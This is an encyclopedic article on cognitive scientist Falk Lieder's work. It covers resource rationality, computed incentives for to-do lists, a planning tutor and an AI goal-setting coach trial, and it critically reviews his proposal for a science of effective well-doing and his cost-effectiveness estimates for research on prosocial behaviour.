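# Falk Lieder's science of effective well-doing and his work on AI for human flourishing

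## Background: limited minds, effective altruism and early AI aids for goals

Falk Lieder is a cognitive scientist who studies how people think, decide and pursue goals, and who builds software meant to help them. His work has gradually turned to the narrower question of how people can do more good for others. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2018, after working in the psychologist Tom Griffiths's laboratory. He then led the Rationality Enhancement Group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, until June 2023. In July 2023 he moved to the psychology department of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he directs the Rational Altruism Lab.

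### Resource rationality and effective altruism

On the classical view in economics, a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility: the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. Nobody can do this sum for most real decisions. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, therefore proposed a standard that a human being could meet. A person is resource-rational if they make the best possible use of limited time and limited mental capacity. The best way of deciding is then the one with the largest value of

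$$\text{expected value of the decision} - \text{expected cost of reaching it}.$$

If a shop sells thirty kettles, a buyer might spend two hours reading every review to find one worth €5 more to them than the first decent one on the shelf. If they value an hour at €10, they would spend time worth €20 to gain €5, so the resource-rational choice is the first decent kettle. The economist Herbert Simon called this rule of thumb, taking the first option that is good enough, "satisficing". The same calculation would probably favour a long search for a flat. A resource-rational person won't always decide well, because working out how long to think also takes thought. They will sometimes act on impulse and sometimes overthink. Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026) set out the theory in their book *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*.

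Effective altruism is the idea of using reason and evidence to decide how to do the most good, and the movement built on that idea. If one charity can prevent a case of blindness for €100 and another needs €1,000, the same donation does ten times as much good at the first, and an effective altruist gives there even if the second has the more moving appeal. Effective altruists compare careers, and the problems a person might work on, in the same way. Critics object that the method favours benefits that are easy to count.

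Lieder's later proposal for a science of effective well-doing combines resource rationality, which concerns how to think given some aim, with effective altruism, which concerns the aim itself. His first AI tools drew only on resource rationality. When people decide by a rule of thumb that fits the situation badly, one can change the situation so that the rule works or teach them a better rule. The Rationality Enhancement Group pursued both approaches, calling the first "cognitive prostheses" and the second "cognitive tutors".

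### Points for a to-do list

The prosthesis is for tasks that are unpleasant now but beneficial later. In 2019 Lieder and his colleagues published a method in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* that attaches points to each task instead of trying to correct the person's short-sightedness. Adding game elements like these to ordinary activities is called gamification. Designers usually choose the points by intuition, but Lieder's team computed them.

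The computation treats a to-do list as a Markov decision process, a standard model in AI for choices that follow one another. A state *s* records which tasks are done. An action *a* brings an immediate reward *r* and leads to a new state *s′*. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The optimal value *V\*(s)* is the total reward a person can still expect from state *s* if they choose as well as possible from there on. The points for an action are

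$$f(s,a,s') = \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s),$$

the discounted value of where the action leads, minus the value of where the person already stands.

Suppose a job application is due at midnight. The applicant still has to write a letter, which has an immediate reward of −4 because it is unpleasant, and then fill in a form (−3). Completing both brings something worth 20. The applicant could instead watch a television series, which is worth +2 now but uses up the evening. Let γ be 0.9. The calculation runs backwards from the state with both tasks done, which is worth 20. With only the letter done, the best course is worth −3 + 0.9 × 20 = 15. With nothing done, it is worth −4 + 0.9 × 15 = 9.5.

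| State and choice | Immediate reward | Points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done: write the letter | −4 | 0.9 × 15 − 9.5 = 4 | 0 |
| Nothing done: watch the series | +2 | 0.9 × 0 − 9.5 = −9.5 | −7.5 |
| Letter done: fill in the form | −3 | 0.9 × 20 − 15 = 3 | 0 |
| Letter done: watch the series | +2 | 0.9 × 0 − 15 = −15 | −13 |

A short-sighted person who considers only the immediate reward watches the series, but if they consider the sum of that reward and the points, they write the letter and then fill in the form. Harder tasks earn more points because the points exactly offset the unpleasantness of the right task. An app can add the same number of points to every option to make the scores more encouraging without changing the options' ranking at each choice.

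The formula also protects against a common failure of incentive schemes, where people collect the bonus in ways that defeat its purpose. Roughly speaking, a detour that ends where it began earns nothing. In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that added rewards are guaranteed to preserve the best course of action only if they have this form, a discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one.

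Lieder's team first tried the method on a game. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, 186 people routed an aeroplane between six cities, where the best route involved accepting losses along the way. Unaided players lost a median of 18.75 points per round, while players whose payoffs included the computed points gained 5.00. Another group got a rule-of-thumb bonus of 50 points for each flight that brought the plane closer to the most profitable city. They did no better than the unaided players, because the bonus made a bad shortcut look like the best route. In a second experiment, with 316 players, stars worked as well as altered payoffs, but only when the number of stars included the payoff. The stars did not help players who had to add them to the payoff themselves.

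The third experiment used an actual to-do list of five writing assignments, with a $20 bonus for anyone who finished all five within ten days. Among the 111 participants, 85.2% of those given computed incentives finished, compared with 56.1% of those without them. Giving every task the same number of points did not help (53.6% finished, against 58.6% with no points). The psychologist Mike Oaksford of Birkbeck, University of London, who had no part in the research, told *Scientific American* that the difference was "quite impressive". However, half of the aided group saw their incentives as virtual dollars, and 92.3% of them finished, compared with 78.6% of those who saw points. Almost all of the benefit came from getting people started, since about 95% of those who completed a first assignment went on to complete the rest, whichever list they had.

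For the fourth experiment, the team recruited 200 people and gave those who took part two equally laborious projects, one worth $20 and one worth $1. With computed points, 11.1% of participants spent time on the $1 project, compared with 32.6% with a plain list and 41.9% when points tracked the length of each task. Badly chosen points may therefore be worse than none. The share who completed the $20 project rose only from 34.9% to 42.2%, a difference that chance could explain.

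These good results came from conditions that suited the method. The researchers wrote the tasks, fixed the pay and measured beforehand how burdensome workers found each assignment, so they could compute *V\** with some confidence. A private to-do list has none of these controls. It is also longer, which is a serious obstacle because a list of *n* tasks has 2ⁿ possible states. Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder (2020), in *Optimal to-do list gamification*, made this manageable by solving the problem in two layers, first across goals and then across the tasks within each goal. For twenty tasks spread evenly over five goals, that cuts the number of states from 1,048,576 to 112. Their program also lengthens the user's time estimates by 39%, since people tend to underestimate how long things take. Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning*,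 added a way to decide which tasks to drop when there isn't time for all of them.

### A tutor for planning

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022), with Lieder as senior author, describes a tutor meant to help people plan better even after they stop using it, unlike a prosthesis, which helps only while it is in use.

To give feedback on people's planning, the team first had to observe it. They used a game in which a player moves a spider through a web, taking three steps from the centre to an edge and collecting the reward at each stop. The rewards are hidden, and each click to reveal one costs $1 of play money, so the clicks stand in for acts of thought. The possible gain or loss grows with each step, from at most 4 on the first to at most 8 on the second and 24 or 48 on the third.

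Next the team computed the best way to plan. They again used a Markov decision process, but this time the states are the player's beliefs *b* and the actions are acts of thinking *c*, either a further click or the decision to stop and move. *Q(b,c)* is the long-run value of an act of thinking, including its cost. An algorithm worked backwards from the end of the game to find *Q* for every case. The best strategy for this web turned out to be simple. The player looks at the far ends first and, on finding a 48, goes there at once without checking the way. It is worth working back towards the centre only if the ends don't settle where to go.

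The tutor then scores each click by how much worse it was than the best available one:

$$\text{loss}(b,c) = \max_{c'} Q(b,c') - Q(b,c).$$

After a poor click, the player has to wait while the program highlights the spots that were worth inspecting. The wait is longer when the loss is larger, and a player who starts moving without any planning has to wait 42 seconds. In a separate experiment with 417 people, the waiting and the highlighting improved scores only when combined.

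Callaway and colleagues compared the tutor with ordinary feedback on the player's moves ("You should have gone left") and with practice alone. On the scale used below, random moves would score 0, and 100 is optimal or close to it.

| Test after training | People recruited | Tutor | Feedback on moves | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 151 | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight planning, same session | 297 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
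| Five-step flight planning, a day later | 297 | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 1,380 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The gains carried over well to a bigger puzzle of the same kind and lasted at least a day, but they mostly disappeared in the road trip task, the test that matters for everyday life. Participants had to find a cheap route to any city with an airport by looking up hotel prices. Prices varied most in the airport cities, so the habit of checking the end first would have helped. Nearly everyone trained by the tutor had that habit by the end of training, yet they used it on only 46.3% of road trips, against 39.4% for people who had practised alone. The tutor's lead over practice alone was 0.18 standard deviations, and its lead over feedback on moves was within the range of chance. This was despite a strong hint before the test, when the researchers told participants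 that the game was a metaphor for life and asked them how its lesson might apply to planning a road trip. Callaway and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound on what to expect outside the laboratory.

They also found that people kept using the strategy where it had no particular advantage, and concluded that this problem needs solving before such tutors are used in practice. They would prefer to skip the toy game and give feedback during the real task, for instance while an admissions officer reads applications.

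### An AI coach against a written questionnaire

Large language models have since made much cheaper help possible, through conversations about a person's goals that need no mathematical model of the task. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested this approach in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, a trial outside Lieder's programme. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to one of three ways of setting three goals for the coming month. One group talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Another answered written questions on much the same topics. The rest only typed in their goals.

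Two weeks later, the 323 people who remained in the analysis rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.45 with the AI coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help. The coach's lead over no help was 0.33 standard deviations and statistically significant. Its lead over the questionnaire was 0.08 and could easily be chance. The questionnaire didn't clearly beat no help either (0.24, p = .076), so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from reflection alone. The app also required people to spend at least 20 minutes on the questionnaire, and 53 of them gave up, which weakens the comparison because those who remained may have been more persistent.

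The evidence for the title's claim about accountability is weaker than the evidence for the main result. People who had talked to Leon felt more answerable for their goals than people who had filled in the questionnaire (by 0.43 standard deviations), and those who felt more answerable reported more progress. In the statistical model, the coach's indirect effect through accountability was 0.15 points on the progress scale, relative to the questionnaire. But the total difference between those two groups was only 0.11 points and not significant. The coach did make a difference compared with no help, but the indirect effect through accountability was not significant in that comparison.

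Schimpf and colleagues also measured whether people pursued their goals out of interest and conviction or from pressure and guilt, and found no difference between the three groups. The coach made goals more specific but did not, on average, bring them closer to what people cared about.

All of these tools take the worth of the goal as given. In the to-do list program, the user enters a value for each goal, and the program calculates points from that number. Someone who enters 20 for a fraud gets the same 4 points for writing the first letter as the job applicant does. Lieder's group recognized part of this problem. In its description of the project *A Digital Companion That Helps People Achieve Their Goals*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes that goal-setting works only if the goals fit the person's values, and the group tested a chatbot to help people set such goals.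 But a goal can fit someone's values and still do nothing for anyone else. A later project description from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *Intelligent Cognitive Prostheses*, includes the further aim of helping people set "prosocial long-term goals". A tool that does this needs some account of which goals do the most good, and in 2021 Lieder and his co-authors called for a new field of research to work that out.

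## The 2021 proposal for a science of effective well-doing

In *Toward a Science of Effective Well-Doing* (2021), Lieder, Prentice and Corwin-Renner proposed a field that would study how people can do more good and develop ways to help them do it. They called it "life improvement science". The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. The Max Planck Institute lists it as a technical report from May 2021, and the UCLA lab's website lists no journal for it. The three published a related journal article in 2022.

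### The case for a new field

*Toward a science of effective well-doing* starts its argument with how much good an ordinary person could do. It uses an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that a vitamin A programme run by Helen Keller International saves one life for every $2,795 it receives, and concludes that the average American might be able to save a life every year by giving away 10% of their income. The income it uses, $62,000, is the median for a household, not a person, and 10% of that would save about two lives a year, or roughly one for each adult in a household of two. Some careers do far more good. The paper credits David Nalin's discovery of a simple treatment for dehydration caused by severe diarrhoea with saving at least 500,000 lives. It also says that most people in rich countries could find a career worth more than one life saved per year, but it takes this from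 a career guide published by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is not a neutral source.

People miss these chances partly because the best ones are unintuitive. Lieder and colleagues note, citing research by Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert and Joshua Greene, that doing good ineffectively often feels better than doing it effectively. People make the problem worse by telling themselves that those who suffer must deserve it, thinking too well of their own conduct and overestimating how selfish others are.

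The next step in the argument, that people can learn to do better, is probably the weakest, because the evidence for it is mixed. The paper's most impressive example is three randomized trials by Sara Heller and colleagues, which tested a programme that taught disadvantaged young people to stop before reacting to a frustrating situation and look for another way of interpreting it. Arrests for violent crime fell by 45–50%. But the programme taught people to do less harm, which is quite different from choosing the career or charity that does the most good. That choice requires rational decision-making, and Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that people who learn its principles on textbook problems make only limited use of them in real life. The planning tutor had the same difficulty with its road trips.

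Finally, the authors argue that very little research addresses the problem. Philosophers, effective altruists and psychologists of wisdom, motivation and rationality each work on parts of it but have little contact with one another. Psychologists of prosocial behaviour have mostly studied kindness, helping and cooperation between individuals, whose long-run benefits to humanity are usually small.

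### A scale from ill-doing to well-doing

Well-doing broadly means acting and thinking in ways that benefit the long-run well-being of humanity. Lieder and colleagues make this more precise with a scale borrowed from utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much well-being as possible, counting everyone's equally. Each act gets a single number for its net effect. Acts that score above zero, such as +12.5, are well-doing, and those that score below zero, such as −143.9, are ill-doing. Effective well-doing is the upper range of what a person could achieve in a given situation. Someone with little money who scores 12.5 out of a possible 13 is therefore very effective, while a billionaire with the same score is not.

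The scale also determines which interventions are worth most, based on how far they move people up it and how many people they move. A programme that shifts a violent person's behaviour from −143.9 to −100 gains 43.9, although that person still does a lot of harm. Turning a slightly inconsiderate neighbour (−1) into a slightly helpful one (+1) moves them from ill-doing to well-doing but gains only 2.

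The authors don't say what an act's effect should be compared with, and the score can depend heavily on this. Suppose a doctor takes a post that an equally good doctor would otherwise have filled. The doctor does a great deal of good compared with leaving the post empty, but almost none compared with what would actually have happened.

Lieder and colleagues draw three distinctions within well-doing, one of which is between intentional and unintentional acts. Well-doing is intentional if the person chose the act because they expected some of its benefits. It is unintentional if they acted for other reasons or by accident, as when a manufacturer sells a life-saving product purely for profit. Ill-doing, however, is intentional even if the person merely foresaw the harm and went ahead, as when a manufacturer knowingly poisons a river for profit.

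Well-doing is reactive when something prompts it, such as a request for help, and proactive when a person asks themselves what good they could do today, makes a plan and carries it out. It is momentary when it consists of day-to-day good deeds, such as comforting a child. The paper's example of long-term well-doing is someone who studies politics and economics to enter parliament one day and persuade the government to spend more on effective development aid. Mastering a concept in economics doesn't immediately help anyone, and the eventual benefit is uncertain, which may be one reason why people avoid such projects. Long-term well-doing can also include personal growth, which means improving one's character, knowledge or skills to do more good later.

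### Why kindness and fulfilment are not enough

A person who covers up a friend's misbehaviour to protect them is acting prosocially, because they mean to help, but this isn't well-doing if the cover-up lets the harm continue. A scientist who wants only to understand something may still benefit humanity, which is well-doing without being prosocial.

Personal fulfilment is also a poor guide to effective well-doing. A family holiday is meaningful to most people and makes them happy, but Lieder and colleagues doubt that it would count as effective well-doing for a physician who could instead volunteer to treat people wounded in an armed conflict. They do count the volunteering, even though many of the patients would die and the work might not make the physician happy.

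This example is hard to reconcile with the authors' claim elsewhere in the paper that it is a misconception that doing good requires sacrificing one's own happiness. The research they cite is largely about ordinary helping. By their own account, only a tiny fraction of the prosocial behaviour that people find fulfilling is effective well-doing, so we can infer little from this research about the physician in the war zone.

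If effective well-doing does sometimes make people less happy, they may not want to learn it. *People Prioritize Well-Being Over Morality in the Context of Self-Improvement* reports three preregistered studies with 252 to 303 participants each. Most participants wanted to improve themselves but weren't particularly interested in becoming more moral. They preferred to improve traits they expected to make them happier and help them reach their goals.

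### From values to action

For momentary good deeds, Lieder and colleagues largely adopt an existing account, in which people respond to compassion, guilt, social norms and what they expect to lose by helping. For long-term well-doing, they add their own model, in which a person's values guide the goals they set, and pursuing those goals takes motivation, planning, decisions and self-control. A process called "meta-control" governs whether, when and how the person sets and pursues goals.

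The future member of parliament cares about poverty (a value), decides to work for better development aid (goal-setting) and studies economics for years (goal pursuit). Meta-control covers whether they ever ask themselves what they want to achieve, and whether they go back to studying on a free evening. Someone who believes planning makes no difference may never begin. In the authors' view, people learn all of this from experience, including which ways of thinking work well, and experience can also change their values. The model is a conceptual sketch that the paper does not test.

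The 2021 proposal sorts the field's questions along two dimensions. Normative questions concern the ideal, descriptive ones concern what people actually do, and prescriptive ones concern advice that real people could follow. Each kind of question can be about function (what well-doing should achieve) or mechanism (the thinking that produces it).

| | Normative | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
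| Function | Which values and goals would do the most good? | What practical advice would steer people towards more beneficial pursuits? | What do people actually strive for? |
| Mechanism | Which ways of setting goals, reasoning and deciding would lead to the most well-doing? | Which strategies should people learn in order to do more good? | Which strategies do people use to run their lives and learn from experience? |

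In charitable giving, for example, a normative question about function is which charity does the most good with a donation, and the corresponding descriptive question is what donors are trying to achieve when they give. Questions about mechanism include how an ideal donor would compare charities and which simple version of that method ordinary donors would actually use.

Lieder and colleagues want researchers to put normative and prescriptive questions first. They follow the vision scientist David Marr, who advised working out what problem a mental system solves before studying how it solves it. Researchers would first establish what the best possible well-doing is, then derive which ways of thinking would produce it, and then test whether people think that way. Lieder's planning research used much the same procedure, but the team could compute the best strategy because the game was small,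 whereas nobody can compute the most good a person could do in a lifetime.

AI plays a fairly small part in these plans. The authors ask how it could help people set better goals, find better plans and make better decisions. They also ask which parts of mentoring, counselling, psychotherapy and coaching a "digital companion" could take over or improve, and whether one could help people learn from experience and become more altruistic. They cite a wearable device that helps children with autism to socialize and Lieder's own work on motivation as grounds for optimism, but neither helps people work out which goals do the most good.

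### Would the research do more good than direct work?

Lieder and colleagues regard life improvement science as a form of effective altruism and describe four ways it could support the movement. Researchers could help people adopt its values, find out what motivates them to act on those values, build tools that help them do so effectively, and identify the conditions in which people flourish.

They go on to argue that this is one of the most effective ways for behavioural scientists to do good. The research would lead future generations to do more good, and to do it better, which would advance every other cause that effective altruists care about. In the long run, they write, this gain will outweigh what the researchers could have achieved by working on those causes directly. Put as a formula, which the paper doesn't do, the claim is roughly

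$$p \times n \times g > d,$$

where *p* is the chance that the research produces something that works, *n* is the number of people it reaches, *g* is the extra good each of them does as a result, and *d* is the good the researchers would have done through direct work.

Suppose a psychologist could save one life a year for 42 years, the working life the paper assumes. If their research has a 1% chance of success, a success would have to lead other people to save 4,200 additional lives to match that on average. That isn't absurd for a method that spreads widely, but the paper gives no estimates of the four quantities. Lieder and others attempted such estimates over the next two years. The argument also has a limit, because making people more altruistic is only useful if enough of them do the direct work.

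### Two definitions and one moral standard

The abstract of *Toward a science of effective well-doing* defines well-doing as "intentional pursuit of prosocial goals and values". In the section on the moral scale, any act with a positive net effect is well-doing, whatever the motive. In the case of the friend, someone who covers up the misbehaviour is intentionally pursuing a prosocial goal, so the act is well-doing by the abstract's definition, but it is ill-doing on the scale if the cover-up does more harm than good.

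This matters for measurement. Researchers can ask people about their intentions, but well-meant acts can do harm. Effects are closer to what Lieder and colleagues care about, but nobody can observe what an act does to all future generations. Lieder and colleagues also haven't settled on one definition. In a different abstract on the Max Planck Institute's page for the paper, they define well-doing by its contribution to humanity's flourishing, but they return to intention in the abstract of their 2022 article.

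A more basic objection to the scale is that it assumes good consequences are all that matters. Imagine a charity worker who could raise much more money for vitamin A by lying to donors. If the lie did no damage of its own, it would score well above zero. A deontologist, who holds that people should follow moral rules, could still call it wrong, and a virtue ethicist would object to the worker's dishonesty. Lieder and colleagues describe both traditions and say that their scale is utilitarian, but they don't argue that utilitarianism is correct. They note that following a society's moral rules can be well-doing, ill-doing or neither.

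A different standard can also change which good deeds rank highest. Contractualists base morality on principles that people could agree to, and many compare the claims of individuals instead of adding up everyone's gains. According to Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, the strength of a person's claim then depends largely on how much that person stands to gain. Suppose a project could spare each of ten million people a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the same money could instead save five people who would otherwise certainly die. Reducing the risk prevents ten deaths on average, so a utilitarian would prefer it. A contractualist may well choose to save the five, because each of them has far more at stake.

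Lieder has defended the underlying view in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Lieder argues that the purpose of morality is to promote everyone's well-being, that science can determine how actions, rules, traits and motives affect well-being, and that objective statements about morality are therefore possible. The conclusion depends on the premise about morality's purpose. Deontologists reject that premise, and measuring well-being could not settle the disagreement.

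Lieder, Cheung and Maier take a more open position in *What is Morality for?*, a commentary accepted by the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They are replying to *Resource-rational contractualism*, in which Sydney Levine and colleagues argue that much of human moral thinking makes sense as an attempt to find mutually beneficial agreements with limited time and mental capacity. Lieder and his coauthors respond that other moral theories can be combined with resource rationality in the same way. One candidate is global consequentialism, which judges rules, motives and character traits, as well as acts, by their consequences.

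The "expected choiceworthiness" in the reply's subtitle is a method for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They score an action under each theory and weight each score by their confidence in that theory. If the charity worker is 60% confident in utilitarianism, under which the lie scores +10, and 40% confident in a rule against lying, under which it scores −30, the lie's weighted score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so they should tell the truth. This method would give rules some weight, but it requires a common scale for the two theories, and philosophers dispute whether there is one. Even if there is, *What is morality for?* is about explaining commonsense morality, so it isn't a defence of the scale from 2021.

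### The conference, the targets and the name

The first Life Improvement Science conference took place online from 9 to 13 June 2021. In *New interdisciplinary conference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organizers asked people to vote on which questions the behavioural sciences should prioritize. Casting more votes improved a person's chances in a raffle with a top prize of $100, so the results may partly reflect who wanted to win. More than 600 people registered for the conference and over 100 researchers joined the community afterwards, according to the Rationality Enhancement Group's *The Life Improvement Science 2021 inaugural conference concluded successfully* (2021). The group tentatively scheduled a second conference for November 2022.

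An undated list, *Grand challenges for life improvement science*, contains twenty aims for the field, many with measurable targets. One is to develop tools that together increase a population's intentional well-doing "by at least two-thirds of a standard deviation". That is ambitious, given that the AI career coach tested by Schimpf and colleagues improved people's progress on their own goals by half as much, compared with no help. Another aim is to persuade groups of people who aren't committed to effective altruism to give at least 0.2% of their combined income to effective charities. For a thousand households earning $62,000 each, this would be $124,000 a year, enough to save about 44 lives at the cost per life used in the 2021 paper.

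Two of the challenges call for advice tools. One is a digital companion that gets people to live by their own values at least 10% more than before, a target it could reach without benefiting anyone else. The other is a career advice system that raises the expected well-doing of people's work by at least 10%, as well as the work's fit with their intrinsic values. Researchers would need a valid measure of well-doing to check this, and developing one is another challenge on the list. Even with such a measure, it is unclear what a 10% increase would mean for someone whose work scores zero or less.

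Lieder, Prentice and Corwin-Renner (2022) made a more modest case in *An interdisciplinary synthesis of research on understanding and promoting well-doing*, published in *Social and Personality Psychology Compass*. The abstract opens with the same sentence as the 2021 paper and again includes a model of the psychology of well-doing, but it omits the claim that this research is one of the most valuable contributions psychology can make this century. The authors want to connect existing fields rather than call for a new one, and to point out opportunities within social and personality psychology. The main gap they identify is the shortage of research on well-doing with large and long-lasting benefits.

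The name "life improvement science" lasted somewhat longer. Lieder and Prentice introduced it in an encyclopedia of quality-of-life research with their entry *Life Improvement Science* (2022), which appeared again in the 2024 edition. Since then Lieder's lab, the Rational Altruism Lab, has largely stopped using the name. In 2026 it listed its research under headings such as "Moral Learning" and "Moral Reflection", with none for life improvement science. It also recommends the 2022 review to its readers, but not the 2021 paper, and on that page the old name appears only in the title of a 2021 video.

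## Estimating what research on doing good is worth, 2022 to 2023

In July 2022 Lieder began publishing estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum to support the 2021 paper's claim that research on well-doing would do more good than direct work. In these posts he makes the narrower claim that a funder who wants people to be happier may achieve more by first funding research on prosocial behaviour than by giving everything to the best existing charity.

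The estimates were part of the Research Priorities Project, in which Lieder and a group of behavioural scientists and effective altruists tried to choose research questions more methodically. They planned to ask psychologists from many areas which questions matter most, and to keep those that scored highest on importance, tractability (how much progress research could make) and neglectedness. They would then rank these questions by how much well-being they estimated a dollar of research on each would produce. Lieder tried out the estimating step on one topic, how people find and adopt a prosocial purpose. His post *Developing interventions for promoting prosocial behavior...* (2022) compares such research with paying for psychotherapy.

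### The value of a new option

A funder with a fixed budget would normally spend it all on the best programme available. Research leaves less money to spend, but it may produce a better programme, and if the new programme turns out worse the funder can ignore it. Lieder therefore defines

$$\text{value of research} = E[(B-R)\times\max(C_{\text{old}},C_{\text{new}})] - E[B\times C_{\text{old}}],$$

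where *B* is the budget, *R* is the cost of the research, and *C* is the good that each dollar does when spent on the old or the new programme. *E* stands for the probability-weighted average. Because the formula already deducts the research money from the budget, any value above zero favours the research.

To illustrate with invented odds, suppose the best existing programme yields 88 hours of happiness per dollar. A $1 million research project has a 5% chance of producing a programme that yields 200 hours per dollar and a 95% chance of producing one that yields 15. The funder would use the new programme only if it yielded 200 hours, so each dollar left after the research would yield an average of 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 88 = 93.6 hours.

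| Budget | Hours without research | Hours with research | Gain per research dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 8,800 million | 99 million × 93.6 ≈ 9,266 million | about 466 |
| $10 million | 880 million | 9 million × 93.6 ≈ 842 million | about −38 |

With the larger budget, the gain per research dollar is 5.3 times what the existing programme yields per dollar. With the smaller one, the research does more harm than good. It breaks even at a budget of about $16.7 million. The new programme would average only 24 hours per dollar, far below the existing programme's 88, so the whole gain comes from the one-in-twenty chance that it succeeds, and depends on having a lot of money to spend on it if it does. The calculation also assumes that the funder learns at no cost which programme is better, and then switches.

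Lieder had posted a shortcut for such cases six days earlier. If research has a probability *p* of making a programme *n* times as good as the best existing one, it is worth funding when

$$p(n-1) > \frac{R}{B-R}.$$

By this rule, a $1 million project roughly breaks even if it has a 1% chance of improving the use of a $1 billion budget by 10%. Lieder called this a surprisingly low bar, given how hard it is to get funding for academic research aligned with effective altruism.

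### Putting numbers on kindness

To apply the formula, Lieder modelled the programme that research might produce on a 12-day online programme that Rachel Baumsteiger had published in 2019. Participants watch an uplifting video, think about what they value and whom they admire, and plan how to help someone on each of the next ten days. They then carry out the plans and write about how it went.

Lieder's model estimates how many extra acts of kindness the programme would lead to, and how much happier those acts would make the people who perform and receive them. An "hour of happiness" is one person's well-being being one standard deviation higher for an hour. The model bases the size of the programme's effect on published results from earlier programmes. Recruiting participants through online advertising would cost about $11 for each person who finishes.

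A new programme would yield an estimated mean of 24 hours of happiness per dollar and a median of 6.6. The benchmark, group therapy for depressed women in Africa of the kind the charity StrongMinds provides, yields 88. But the estimates for new programmes vary widely, with a standard deviation of 53.1 hours, and the top 5% are above 116.8. An online programme can also reach millions of people. Lieder assumed that funders would have between $10 million and $1 billion to spend on well-being, and estimated that doing the research and then funding the better of the two programmes would be 7.5 times as cost-effective as funding the existing one.

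That makes the spread of the estimates matter more than their average, and the spread comes from published studies. Small trials give scattered results even when the programmes they test are equally good. If some of the spread is noise of this kind, the model overestimates the chance of finding an outstanding programme.

The estimate also leaves out much of what the 2021 paper called for in the new field. The model counts only kindness between individuals, which, according to that paper, has little long-run benefit. Lieder later acknowledged that Baumsteiger's programme does little to direct people towards effective ways of helping, and suggested that programmes designed to do so could be much more cost-effective.

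### From 110 times to 7.5

The first version of the post estimated that the research was 110 times as cost-effective as StrongMinds, not 7.5 times. A commenter whom Lieder addresses as Michael praised the model's structure but found its numbers "optimistic to the point of being impossible". In the model, people performed 32 acts of kindness a day, each worth 0.7 hours of happiness. That is about 22 hours of happiness per person per day of kindness, but the average person is awake for only 17 hours. Michael also doubted that a short programme could lead each participant to perform 1,600 extra kind acts, and guessed that this number was about a thousand times too high.

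Lieder replied that the 22 hours were a sum over everyone the person had been kind to that day, including strangers, colleagues, customers and family. Divided among more than a dozen people, they might come to one or two hours each, and some of the benefit could last into the next day. This answers the objection about waking hours, but it doesn't make 32 kind acts a day plausible. In the same reply, he conceded that the estimate was too optimistic and that one of the four studies used to estimate the frequency of kind acts seemed to give far too high a figure.

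Lieder checked the figures and found that some came from very unusual settings. In one source, researchers watched infants interact with adults for ten minutes, and another source counted prosocial behaviour in television series. Without these sources, the estimated number of extra kind acts per person fell from 1,600 to 64. Lieder also replaced the assumed cost of reaching people with data on online advertising, and the headline figure fell to 7.5.

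Some of Michael's doubts still apply after the correction. Sixty-four acts are still about 40 times as many as Michael's guess implied. More broadly, Michael worried that psychologists often report huge effects that later studies fail to replicate, and that the model multiplies several such effects together. Lieder answered that most of the inputs came from meta-analyses, which pool many studies and are more reliable than any one of them. But pooling doesn't remove the bias from journals publishing mainly successful trials. Lieder's notes on a later version of the model still list publication bias in one of the meta-analyses as a problem to address.

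The evidence for Baumsteiger's own programme is thin too. Lieder's calculations compare a group of 43 people, whose average score for prosocial behaviour rose from 4.08 to 4.80, with a group of 32, whose average rose from 4.62 to 4.84. If the larger group took the programme, as the reported benefit suggests, it started lower and finished at about the same level as the other group. A group that happens to start low will often improve without any help.

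Michael did not think these problems made the research worthless. If the programme probably does very little, the case for studying it rests on the small chance that it does more, and Michael thought that chance was much higher than one in 100,000. He later suggested using a prediction market to forecast which of the underlying studies would replicate, and Lieder welcomed the idea.

### How much of a budget should go to research?

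In August 2022 Lieder extended the argument beyond psychology in *Finding before funding*, written with Joel McGuire of the Happier Lives Institute, who contributed in a personal capacity. They asked how a funder should split a fixed budget between developing new programmes and running the best existing ones. In more than 300 million simulations, the funder first paid for between 0 and 1,000 research projects, then spent the rest on the best programme then available.

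For causes with at least $100 million, the best strategy started by putting at least 52% of annual spending into research. With $1 billion, the initial share rose to between 64% and 72%. Averaged over the simulations, this strategy did 23% to 56% more good than spending everything on existing programmes. By Lieder and McGuire's count, GiveWell had put 1.6% of its grant money since 2014 into projects with a research component, and the foundation Open Philanthropy about 25%.

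The long-run recommendation is less clear. A footnote converts the 52% into about 28.6% of all the money ever spent on a cause, since research comes first and deployment continues for years. But according to a reply in the comments to a reader who asked about timing, research and existing programmes should receive roughly equal totals over the long term.

Readers mostly disputed how good new programmes are on average. Lieder and McGuire had tried values from 10% to 110% of the cost-effectiveness of the best existing programme, and treated them all as equally likely. A commenter named Marshall objected that the best programmes are outliers, so a typical new one is unlikely to be even half as good. Another commenter agreed that the upper values were implausible, at least in global health, where people have already tried many programmes and few are excellent. But this commenter thought funders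 were probably still underinvesting in research. Lieder agreed that historical data should settle the matter, and added that an attempt to refine the best existing programme would start from well above 50%.

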